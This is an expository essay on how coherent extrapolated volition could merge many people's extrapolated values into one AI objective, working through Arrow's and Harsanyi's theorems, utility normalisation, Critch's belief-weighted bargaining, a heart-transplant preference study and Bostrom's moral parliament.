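# Formal models for merging many people's values into one AI objective, and coherent extrapolated volition

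## What coherent extrapolated volition asks of a rule for merging values

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for the goal of a very advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, published it in 2004 through the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under CEV, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had reasoned further, and then act on the wishes those better-informed people would share. It would not follow its programmers' preferences or a fixed list of moral principles.

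An AI that does this needs a rule for turning many people's values into a single objective. In social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, this is called an aggregation rule. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes in ordinary language how the merged result should behave, but he offers no formula and warns that the method would take "actual math and stuff". Researchers have since built formal models that could supply the rule, including weighted sums of utility, simulated bargaining and voting procedures. Judging them takes a clear understanding of what CEV requires and a little of the mathematics of preference.

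### Whose wishes, and which version of them

Yudkowsky begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating from Fred's decision to his volition means taking a model of his mind, improving it in certain respects, and seeing what the improved Fred chooses.

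Ignorance of a fact is easier to correct for than a motive the person would reject. Suppose that Fred has decided to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition because Fred would repudiate it if he were the person he wishes to be. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account on the online reference site Arbital, lists three improvements: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better, with some gain in self-control.

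The 2004 paper adds three rough measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is unpredictability, as when the improved Fred might go either way. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, who at long distance would find it incomprehensible. A merging rule that takes only one finished set of preferences per person cannot take these measures into account.

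Coherent extrapolated volition counts everyone now alive, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, but excludes animals, the dead and future generations, at least at the start. Arbital gives two reasons for this boundary. First, if people would decide on reflection that animals deserve a say, their extrapolated selves can grant it, whereas designers who include animals from the start may make a mistake permanent. Second, "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people who might otherwise fight over the AI can agree on.

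A reader commenting beneath the Arbital page disputes that second ground. Rich people might want weights that follow present influence, and parents of large families might want weight for future generations. Equal weights would also take influence from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so they seem a poor way to stop those people from defecting.

Seth Baum argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers must make three decisions before the process starts: standing (whose values count), measurement (how the AI learns them) and aggregation (how it combines them). They can't leave these to a later vote, because even a vote on who may vote needs an electorate. He gives the example of women in the United States, who first gained the franchise when men voted to extend it. Yudkowsky grants that programmers choose the starting point and that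 the choice may have large effects, but he hopes that a decent starting procedure can find a better successor. The choice of aggregation rule is therefore one of the few places where the designers' own judgement enters CEV directly.

### What counts as coherent

Yudkowsky, quoted on LessWrong's wiki page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses "coherent" to restrict the AI, not to predict that human wishes agree. The AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that cohere, and keep acceptable paths open where those wishes diverge. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, however far their wishes were extrapolated, would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings to them.

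In 2004, Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are free of muddle and spread on the point at issue, with no strong disagreement. Coherence rises as more people agree and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and it falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. A majority vote is therefore not enough, since in the paper's example a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Arbital applies this idea to animal welfare, arguing that a small group that strongly objects to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because few people would gain much from it in a rich future. A small group could also do this in the parliamentary model, where each party uses its limited influence on what it cares about most.

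The 2004 rules also require less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one, and distance weakens positive instructions faster than vetoes. Suppose our remote future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but quite a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

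It is unclear how binding these rules are. Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky withdraws them from the AI's initial procedure because requiring near-consensus could block improvements to the procedure itself. He keeps them as a guess about the kind of world people might choose to live in. A formal model that treats "yes" and "no" alike therefore does not clearly fail as a model of CEV, but one that ignores strength of preference would fit poorly with both the 2004 paper and the later account.

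Extrapolated people may also agree on almost nothing. Yudkowsky in 2004 accepts "humanity does not want anything in this sense" as a possible answer, and says an AI must not manufacture agreement to avoid giving it. According to Arbital, however, the AI should ignore local disagreement, but disagreement about everything would suggest that the designers had chosen a silly way to extrapolate.

Arbital also describes two guests who want juice when the host can bring only one kind. The host should look for a kind that both like. Failing that, the host should pick one that one guest likes and the other doesn't mind, and flip a coin to decide who gets the better deal. This is a sensible compromise, but the pizza case called for abstaining. Neither account gives a general rule for when the AI should compromise and when it should abstain. Abstaining isn't neutral either, because the future that results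 may still suit one side far better than the other.

### Two jobs, extrapolating and merging

A little notation separates the two jobs. Let mᵢ stand for the present mind of person i and vᵢ for that person's extrapolated values. In the tidiest version an extrapolation procedure E works on one person at a time, and an aggregation rule F then combines the results:

vᵢ = E(mᵢ) for each person, and the AI's objective = F(v₁, …, vₙ).

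Parts of the 2004 paper fit this picture. Asked how extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky describes a detailed model of each individual mind, to which the AI adds knowledge and time for thought. But the best-known sentence of the paper also asks what we would wish if we "had grown up farther together", and he insists that the AI should not extrapolate the person you would become "alone in a padded cell". People would influence one another inside the extrapolation. The procedure then has to take everyone at once:

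(v₁, …, vₙ) = E(m₁, …, mₙ).

Some of the merging now happens inside E, before F receives any input. A persuasive minority could use argument or charm there to get outcomes that it would not get from a fair F. In another answer, Yudkowsky goes further and describes the target as the volition of a population, in which individual detail may be lost.

Researchers disagree about whether extrapolation makes values easier to merge. Yudkowsky expects that it often will, because many quarrels rest on errors of fact, bad solutions to problems, or impulses that people would disown. He adds that hatreds point in opposite directions and cancel, whereas the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, suspects that coherence and extrapolation conflict. He observes that humans are close together compared with all possible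 minds, but much more so in everyday decisions than in large-scale ones. A Marxist and a libertarian may behave alike at dinner and still want very different worlds, and a superintelligence would be choosing between worlds. No one can run the extrapolation to find out who is right, so a merging rule for CEV should not assume that the extrapolated values will nearly agree.

The difficulty also arises outside CEV. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on aligning AI with human values tends to rely on social aggregation, often implicitly.

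### Three people and three futures

Suppose that extrapolation is complete and that humanity consists of Ana, Ben and Chloe. They must share one of three futures, A, B or C. Their extrapolated preferences are these:

| Future | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are utilities. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the person prefers outcomes with higher numbers and gambles with higher average numbers. A gamble is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Ana's 0.7 for B means that she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Chloe would swap B for an even chance of C or A.

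If we knew only that Ana ranks A above B above C, we would have ordinal information. Scores of 1, 0.7 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do scores of 1, 0.01 and 0. Cardinal information distinguishes the two cases. In the first, B is most of the way up from Ana's worst future to her best, while in the second it is barely better than the worst.

Even cardinal utilities have no natural zero or unit. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees but measure the same temperatures. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 30 and add 20, they become 50, 41 and 20, but she would still make the same choices between outcomes or gambles. In general, u and au + b describe the same preferences for any positive a and any b.

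This freedom is harmless for one person, but it can change the result when utilities are added across people. In the table, A totals 2 and B totals 1.9, so a rule that adds utilities picks A. Multiplying Chloe's utilities by 2 doesn't change her preferences, but it raises B's total to 2.4 while A's stays at 2, so B wins. B overtakes A once the multiplier passes 1.2, and C, Chloe's favourite, wins once it passes 2.8. The rule gives no answer until someone decides how much one unit of Chloe's utility counts relative to one unit of Ana's.

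Settling this requires an interpersonal comparison, which is a claim that something matters more to one person than another thing matters to someone else. The table already contains one implicitly. Everyone's utilities are scaled to run from 0 for the worst future to 1 for the best, and this normalisation treats the gap between best and worst as equally important to all three people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes an objection to comparisons that equate people's most preferred outcomes. They put someone content with cheap food on a level with someone satisfied only by caviar, which is not obviously fair.

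### The Pareto condition and Arrow's theorem

The Pareto condition needs no comparison between people. It requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever everyone in the group does. If we add a fourth future in which an AI turns all three people into paperclips, and each of them ranks it last, the condition places it below A, B and C, as CEV would. The condition does not rank A, B and C against one another, because Chloe disagrees with the other two on every pair. The condition, extended to gambles, is also a premise of Harsanyi's theorem, which leads to weighted sums of utility.

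The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that a rule that must handle any preferences cannot both satisfy this condition and give each person a private sphere in which their own preference prevails. The choice of pizza toppings, which CEV is supposed to leave alone, looks very much like such a sphere.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, also an economist, asked what any rule could do with rankings alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his requirements in their modern form:

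- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a ranking of all the options, with ties allowed but no cycles.
- It satisfies the Pareto condition.
- It has no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- Its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with more than two options no rule meets all five. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ana, Ben and Chloe don't produce a cycle, because two of them rank A over B over C. But designers of a CEV cannot know in advance what extrapolated people will want, so they can hardly restrict the rule to cases like this one.

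CEV does not require a complete ranking, which leaves one way around Arrow's theorem. A rule that ranks one option above another only when everybody does so meets all of Arrow's requirements except the demand to rank everything. Its weakness is that a single dissenter can prevent it from ranking a pair of options, and it would leave A, B and C unranked. Yudkowsky's graded notion of coherence lies somewhere between this unanimity rule and a full ranking, and a formal model would have to specify where.

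The other exit is richer input. Arrow assumed ordinal information because he saw no meaning in adding one person's utility to another's. Cardinal utilities by themselves do not help, as Sen showed. If Chloe's scale is arbitrary, the rule must give the same answer whether or not someone multiplies her numbers by 2, and so it can make no use of how strongly she feels compared with Ana. Comparisons between people are what lift the impossibility, and even a limited kind is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through several:

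| What one can compare across people | Example of a rule it permits |
|---|---|
| Levels: who is better off than whom | Maximin: choose the option whose worst-off person fares best |
| Units: whose gain or loss is larger | Utilitarian sum: choose the option with the highest total |
| Zero: who falls below a fixed threshold | Head count: choose the option that leaves fewest people below it |

If the numbers for Ana, Ben and Chloe are comparable as they stand, maximin selects B, where the worst-off person has 0.5 rather than 0. The sum selects A, and so does a majority vote. The three people's preferences don't determine which rule is right. The wording of CEV doesn't settle it either, because two of the three firmly want A and the third strongly objects to it.

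Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to have people grade the options on a shared scale, with grades such as "good" and "poor", and then rank the options by, for instance, their median grade. This works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their thresholds for the grades can differ widely, a closely related impossibility result applies.

### Five questions for any model

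1. What input does the model need? Rankings are easier to come by than utilities over gambles, and either is far simpler than a readout of a brain. A model may also assume that extrapolation has already taken place, or attempt it.

2. How does it compare people? Some models state a weight for each person openly. Others put the comparison into a normalisation, a common set of grades or a measure of distance.

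3. What does it do under disagreement? CEV wants strong minorities to count and wants the AI to leave some matters alone. A model might instead split the difference, draw lots, or return a winner every time.

4. How far can hostile preferences bend it? Some people may want others to suffer even after full reflection. In a note of 2023 on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts that one version of the parliamentary model would let a tiny group of this sort dictate the future. Large groups pose a different problem. Arbital imagines that 90% of extrapolated humanity would permit slavery for artificial minds, and proposes that the extrapolated contributors to the project get a yes-or-no vote on the result. After a "no", the AI would extrapolate everyone again, minus those parts of people that would disregard others if they held unchecked power, and a second "no" would shut it down. This remedy changes the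 input and leaves the merging rule untouched. Deliberate manipulation is a further danger: according to GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of later work from Seth Baum's institute, people can manipulate standing, measurement and aggregation alike.

5. Can anyone compute it? Yudkowsky asks for a starting procedure that is well defined "in an engineering sense", and thinks that only a generally intelligent AI could carry out the extrapolation. A merging rule may be exact on paper and still demand more computation than any machine could perform, or it may run today on a few thousand survey answers.

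## Adding up utilities: Harsanyi's theorem applied to extrapolated people

The simplest merging rule multiplies each person's utilities by a weight, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. With equal weights, this rule narrowly picks future A for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Many other rules exist, but Harsanyi's 1955 theorem makes a weighted sum hard to avoid for any AI that treats risk consistently and never overrides a unanimous wish.

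### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, made three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk.
- The group's preferences obey them too. In CEV, the group's preferences are the AI's.
- The Pareto condition holds for gambles as well as for certain outcomes.

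Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms. Completeness means that any two gambles can be compared, and transitivity that the comparisons never run in a circle. Independence means that mixing the same chance of some third thing into two gambles does not change which is better. Continuity means that nothing is so good or so bad that long enough odds could not offset it. Given all this, the group's utility for any option x must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, apart from the usual freedom to choose a zero and a unit:

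W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with fruit. In a version of their example with Ana and Chloe, both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). An apple has utility *a* for Ana, and a strawberry has utility *s* for Chloe. The group assigns utility 1 to both getting bananas and 0 to both getting coconuts. The problem is to find the group's utility when Ana gets an apple and Chloe gets a strawberry.

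1. Compare two coin flips. In one, heads gives Ana the apple and Chloe the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ana the apple and Chloe a coconut, and tails gives Ana a coconut and Chloe the strawberry. Each woman has an even chance of her fruit in both flips, so neither cares which one takes place. By the Pareto condition, the group can't care either.

2. The group values a gamble at the average of its outcomes. The two flips can only be equally good if giving both women their fruit is worth as much as giving Ana hers alone plus giving Chloe hers alone.

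3. If Chloe has a coconut whatever happens, only Ana has anything at stake, and the group must follow her preferences. Let w be the group's value for a banana for Ana and a coconut for Chloe. An apple for Ana is then worth a × w. In the same way a strawberry for Chloe is worth s × v, where v is the group's value for a banana for Chloe and a coconut for Ana.

The answer is the weighted sum aw + sv. The weights w and v express how much the group values giving one woman her best outcome and the other her worst, and the premises don't determine them. If the group must also prefer what one person prefers whenever everyone else is indifferent, every weight is positive. Harsanyi's original condition required only that the group be indifferent when everyone is, so it allows zero or negative weights, and an AI that served only Chloe would satisfy it.

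The proof also assumes that Ana's fruit doesn't limit Chloe's. This assumption fails in CEV because everyone shares the same future, so Ana cannot live in A while Chloe lives in C. The theorem still holds without it, but the weights may no longer be unique. For example, Ana and Ben have identical utilities, so weights of 1, 1 and 1 rank the futures exactly as weights of 2, 0 and 1 do, and nobody could tell from the AI's ranking whether it counted Ben.

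### Equality and coin flips

People who value equality for its own sake will object to the first step of the proof. One coin flip gives both women the fruit they hoped for or leaves both with coconuts, while the second is certain to favour one woman over the other. An egalitarian may prefer the first flip, even though each woman's prospects are the same in both. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers therefore accept the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles.

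AlexMennen defends the condition in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. He argues that an AI with an extra term for equality could end up making a choice that every single person opposes. In the comments he gives an example directed at maximin, the rule that favours the worst-off. Two people have these utilities:

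| Option | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 4 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 4 | 0 |

The AI will face one of two choices, P against Q or Q against R, with equal probability. Maximin picks Q in either case, so each person expects 1. A rule that adds utilities picks P in the first case and R in the second, so each person expects 2. Before they know which choice is coming, both would vote to replace maximin with the sum. This is a good argument for an AI that will make many decisions, because gains in some can offset losses in others, but it is weaker for a single irreversible choice of future.

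Another commenter on the post raises a different objection, this one to the group axioms. Suppose six people all want one indivisible slice of pie. Rolling a die seems fair, but an agent that obeys the expected-utility axioms can never strictly prefer the roll to every one of its possible results. The same problem arises in Arbital's example of a host who flips a coin to decide which guest gets the better deal on juice. When the totals tie, a weighted sum ranks the coin flip equal to either outcome, but never higher. If one guest likes juice slightly more, maximizing the sum gives that guest the better deal every time.

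### Where the weights might come from

Harsanyi thought the theorem supported a form of utilitarianism even for someone who doubts that comparing utilities between people means anything. Just as a rational person must act as if they assigned probabilities to hypotheses, however weak the evidence, he argued, a moral person must act as if they compared different people's utilities. By this argument, an AI that implements CEV will make such comparisons whether or not its designers intend it to, but they still need some other basis for choosing which comparisons to build in.

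Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that an impartiality principle would require everyone's utility to be measured on one scale. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. But applying it requires already knowing when Ana and Chloe are equally well off.

Even then, the sum may not measure total well-being. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, records that Amartya Sen and others refused to treat the result as an argument for utilitarianism. The utilities come from choices between gambles, and those choices reflect a person's caution as well as how much they stand to gain. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a higher total utility than one with 10 and one with 0, although total well-being is the same. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian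 Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a partial answer. They start with an independent utilitarian ranking of riskless options and prove that anyone who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of the same sum, but they leave the weights open.

CEV is based on people's wishes rather than their well-being, so whether the sum counts as "utilitarian" matters little to it. However, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes giving more weight to strongly felt wishes, and the utilities in the sum may not measure that strength. Ana's utility of 0.7 for B may show that she wants B quite strongly, or only that she dislikes gambling.

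Designers could also leave the weights partly open. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop the completeness axiom for individuals and for the group, and obtain a set of utilitarian rules instead of a single rule. If Chloe's weight could be anything from 1 to 1.5 while Ana's and Ben's stay at 1, C ranks last under every rule in the set, but the order of A and B depends on the rule. An AI that acted only on rankings common to all the rules would reject C and abstain from choosing between A and B, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by coherence. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, recommends such incomplete rankings for conflicts between ethical objectives. He admits that it is hard to say what an agent should do when two options are incomparable. It could ask a human, choose at random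 or do nothing, but he considers none of these ideal.

### An impossibility theorem against CEV

In March 2013, an anonymous contributor to LessWrong argued in *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* that CEV cannot escape Arrow's impossibility theorem by using cardinal utilities, citing Schmeidler and Kalai's *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1977).

Schmeidler and Kalai studied rules that combine people's expected-utility preferences into expected-utility preferences for the group. Such a rule may use everything in people's preferences, but the zero and unit of each person's utility scale carry no meaning. They proved that no such rule can satisfy the cardinal counterparts of Arrow's conditions and also be continuous, meaning that a small change in people's preferences never makes the group's preferences jump. Without continuity, the impossibility disappears.

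The people in Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem already have expected-utility preferences, and continuity is an extra demand on the rule that merges those preferences. The contributor misapplied this condition to individuals in concluding that a CEV would have to model human preferences without a continuity axiom, or else sacrifice either fairness or transitivity. Escaping the theorem would not require a different model of the individual mind.

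In the most popular reply, a commenter called Qiaochu_Yuan thought Harsanyi's theorem more relevant than Arrow's. If people have actual utility functions with meaningful scales, one can add them, and Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem does not cover that procedure. If the scales are arbitrary, one can normalise them first, but the normalised sum then violates cardinal independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the group's preferences among some options depend only on people's preferences among those options. Qiaochu_Yuan also doubted that Schmeidler and Kalai had chosen the right definition of continuity.

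I accept only part of that reply. Harsanyi's theorem proves that some weights exist for one fixed set of people with fixed preferences. If Chloe changed her mind, it would allow entirely different weights. The designers of a CEV need a procedure that sets the weights for any set of preferences, and Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem is about procedures of this kind. The two results are compatible. Harsanyi's supports adding utilities, while theirs shows that no method of choosing the scales from preferences alone will have every property one might like.

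### How an unwanted option changes the winner

Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 cancels arbitrary multipliers, such as the doubling of Chloe's utilities that made B win. With this rescaling, A wins when the only options are A, B and C.

Now add a fourth future, D, worth −1 to Ana and Ben and 0 to Chloe. Everybody prefers B to it. Chloe's range is unchanged, but Ana's and Ben's now run from −1 to 1, so the rule adds 1 to each of their utilities and halves the result:

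| Future | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, and D was never going to happen. Including D halves Ana's and Ben's influence over the choice among the other three futures, which has the same effect as doubling Chloe's. If D were worth −9 to Ana and Ben, their ranges would be ten units long and the totals would be 2.0 for A, 2.44 for B and 2.8 for C. Chloe's favourite, C, would then win because Ana and Ben dislike D so much. The Borda count, a voting rule based on rankings, has a similar weakness.

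Pearce (2021) does not see this as a fault, and argues in *Individual and Social Welfare* that Arrow should never have imposed independence on ethical methods of aggregation. The example gives this view some support, since D shows that the gap between A and C is only half of what Ana could lose. In the LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky made a related point by imagining an auction in which every party has the same amount of money and can pay to prevent outcomes as well as to bring them about. Removing an outcome that was not going to win could change what people pay to block it, and he thought that it morally should.

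A fixed list of options would at least prevent anyone from manipulating the result by adding new ones. For CEV, the natural list is every future an AI could bring about. But then the most extreme futures set everyone's scale. Someone who dreads one remote possibility would lose influence over ordinary choices, just as Ana and Ben did.

Stretching everyone's utilities to the same range also hides how much more one person has at stake than another. Adding raw utilities would preserve the difference, if the raw scales were comparable between people, but it would also allow a utility monster, a being that gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximizing the sum gives it nearly everything. The writer Gwern Branwen warned that people would then have an incentive to turn themselves into utility monsters, much as candidates have an incentive to stuff ballot boxes. AlexMennen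 replied elsewhere that giving such a being a small weight would limit its influence on the sum. That is true, but somebody has to decide who counts as a monster, and the theorem doesn't specify how.

Hostile wishes are a further problem because a weighted sum counts a wish to see others suffer in the same way as a wish for music. Lowering the weight of the person with the hostile wish also lowers the weight of everything else that person wants.

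### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of each action. Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) studies what happens when people's probabilities differ. In one example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one.

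If the robot always splits the cake, both get 20. Suppose instead that it gives everything to Alice if the cake is red and everything to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. A robot that maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights can't follow it. If Alice's share of the weight is between a third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Above two thirds she gets the whole cake, and below a third Bob does. At exactly a third or two thirds, the robot can choose between two options, but every policy open to it is still worse for Alice or Bob than the one they both prefer.

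Critch proved that a policy that cannot be improved for one party without hurting the other must do two things. It must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and it must shift the weights as evidence comes in:

weight of person j now = starting weight of j × probability that j gave to what the AI has observed.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, a split scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. In effect, the AI settles a bet between them, and over time it gives more weight to whoever predicts its observations better. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the same result, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops it further. When the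 parties have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel, the weights stay constant, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

AlexMennen argued that extrapolation solves this problem, because an AI could form more accurate probabilities than anyone and then work out what each person would want given those probabilities. Everyone would then share one set of beliefs, so Harsanyi's theorem would apply. This argument is persuasive for questions like the colour of a cake. The bet appeals to both Alice and Bob only because at least one of them is badly wrong, and better-informed versions of them would not both expect to win.

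The answer is less clear for beliefs that evidence does not settle. Two people who start from different prior probabilities can see the same evidence and still disagree. Critch's model assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have no wish to revise their own, so it describes the disagreements that remain after discussion. A commenter on AlexMennen's post similarly said that the answer depends on what prior probabilities really are and whether people share them. Designers could remove the obstacle by imposing the AI's priors on everyone. This may be reasonable, but it is a further decision about extrapolation, and the merging rule would depend on it.

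Correcting people's beliefs before adding up their utilities also creates a political difficulty. Yudkowsky hopes that CEV will give people less reason to fight over the AI, and Critch similarly wants nations to find a shared system more attractive than an arms race. But people will decide whether to cooperate based on the beliefs they have today. With their current beliefs, Alice and Bob would both prefer the bet to the split, so an AI that corrected those beliefs first would offer them a deal that looks worse to each of them.

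Even where Critch's result applies, it does not determine the starting weights. He points out that serving one party and ignoring the other also meets his condition, and that no one would expect two nations to agree to that arrangement. A usable method would have to consider what each party could get without an agreement, as in bargaining theory.

### Averaging in practice

Researchers already merge real people's values by averaging. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 members of academic communities what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Participants compared pairs of imaginary results, such as one with more years of life gained and another with fewer deaths on the waiting list. After about 40 questions on average, an algorithm had estimated how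 much weight each person gave to six objectives. The researchers scaled each person's weights to add up to 1 and took the mean:

| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients transplanted within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
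| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

They then trained an allocation policy to maximise the averaged utility and tested it in a simulator on events from April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for current US policy. The scores are based on the participants' own averaged weights, so they show that a merged objective can guide a working system, but not that the merger was fair. A policy that gave each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain reached 92%, which suggests that the finer details of the averaging made little difference here.

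The choice of normalisation could still matter. Zilberstein and colleagues note that averaging needs a common normalisation, and they use two, one that makes a person's weights add up to 1 and one that makes the squares of the weights add up to 1. Someone who cares about a single objective has a weight of 1 under either. Someone who cares equally about all six objectives has a weight of about 0.17 on each under the first and 0.41 under the second, which is nearly two and a half times as much total weight. Neither is obviously the right way to give people an equal say.

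Averaging also hides minorities with strong views. For biologically disadvantaged patients, whose blood type or antibodies make a match harder to find, the standard deviation exceeds the mean. Participants clearly differed a good deal on this objective, but the policy uses only the mean of 0.10.

The study simplified the task by assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six objectives. This model predicted about 76% of participants' answers to ten further questions, or 80% when the researchers excluded answers of "too close to call". They also proved that without some structure like this, finding the option with the highest total utility for even two people can require information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Adding utilities is easy once they are known, but an AI choosing among whole futures would have to consider far more than six objectives.

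Stuart Armstrong, who doubted that extrapolation would make people's values cohere, is not very worried about this step. He has written about the theoretical difficulties of merging utilities, but thinks that in practice one can put them on some not too unreasonable scale, add them and maximise the total. The heart study does roughly this. David Manheim, another AI safety researcher, is less confident. He cites the impossibility results and the computational difficulty of ensuring that nobody can exploit the merged preferences through a series of bets. He also suspects that many of the same problems arise within a single person, whose extrapolated values may conflict.

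Armstrong's optimism seems justified where people broadly agree about what matters and mistakes can be corrected. But in the three-person example, several scales that are "not too unreasonable" lead to different futures. CEV requires merging people's values, although Armstrong notes that extrapolating values has other uses that don't, such as building AIs that have little impact on the world.

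## Bargaining in an imagined parliament

People who disagree about a shared decision often bargain over it, and they don't need a common scale of utility to do it. Chloe can tell whether a deal is better for her than no deal without comparing her wishes with Ana's. The terms they reach will depend on what each would get if the talks failed, which a weighted sum leaves out.

### Delegates for theories, then for people

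In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an imaginary parliament for a different problem, which is how someone should act without knowing which moral theory is correct. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does whatever they decide. Suppose someone gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest sum of happiness. Bostrom expects this person to live mostly selfishly but donate some income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on nearly everything else to get that.

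Under ordinary majority voting, the 90 egoists would have no reason to offer the 10 utilitarians anything. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, with an option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. Believing in the lottery gives delegates a reason to bargain with even a small party, without leaving the actual outcome to chance.

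The researcher Newberry and the philosopher Toby Ord, who developed the idea with Bostrom, take it further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They imagine a diner called Kira choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty delegates in her imagined parliament care only about human welfare and mildly prefer the pie. Thirty care about pigs but not clams, ten care about all animals, and twenty hold that eating pork is always forbidden. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win because no delegate strongly objects to it, even though few rank it first.

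On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses this parliament for CEV, with extrapolated people in place of moral theories, so that a minority could spend its influence on protecting animals. He argues against having the designers build in that protection so that nobody has to use influence on it, because people who don't share the concern might think this unfair, and the programmers have no particular reason to side against them.

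Bostrom's trick fits CEV awkwardly. Newberry and Ord admit that delegates in a real parliament would eventually notice that the lottery never happens, but they can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know. CEV, however, is supposed to be based on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knows, so the designers would have to make an exception and hide how the AI counts their votes.

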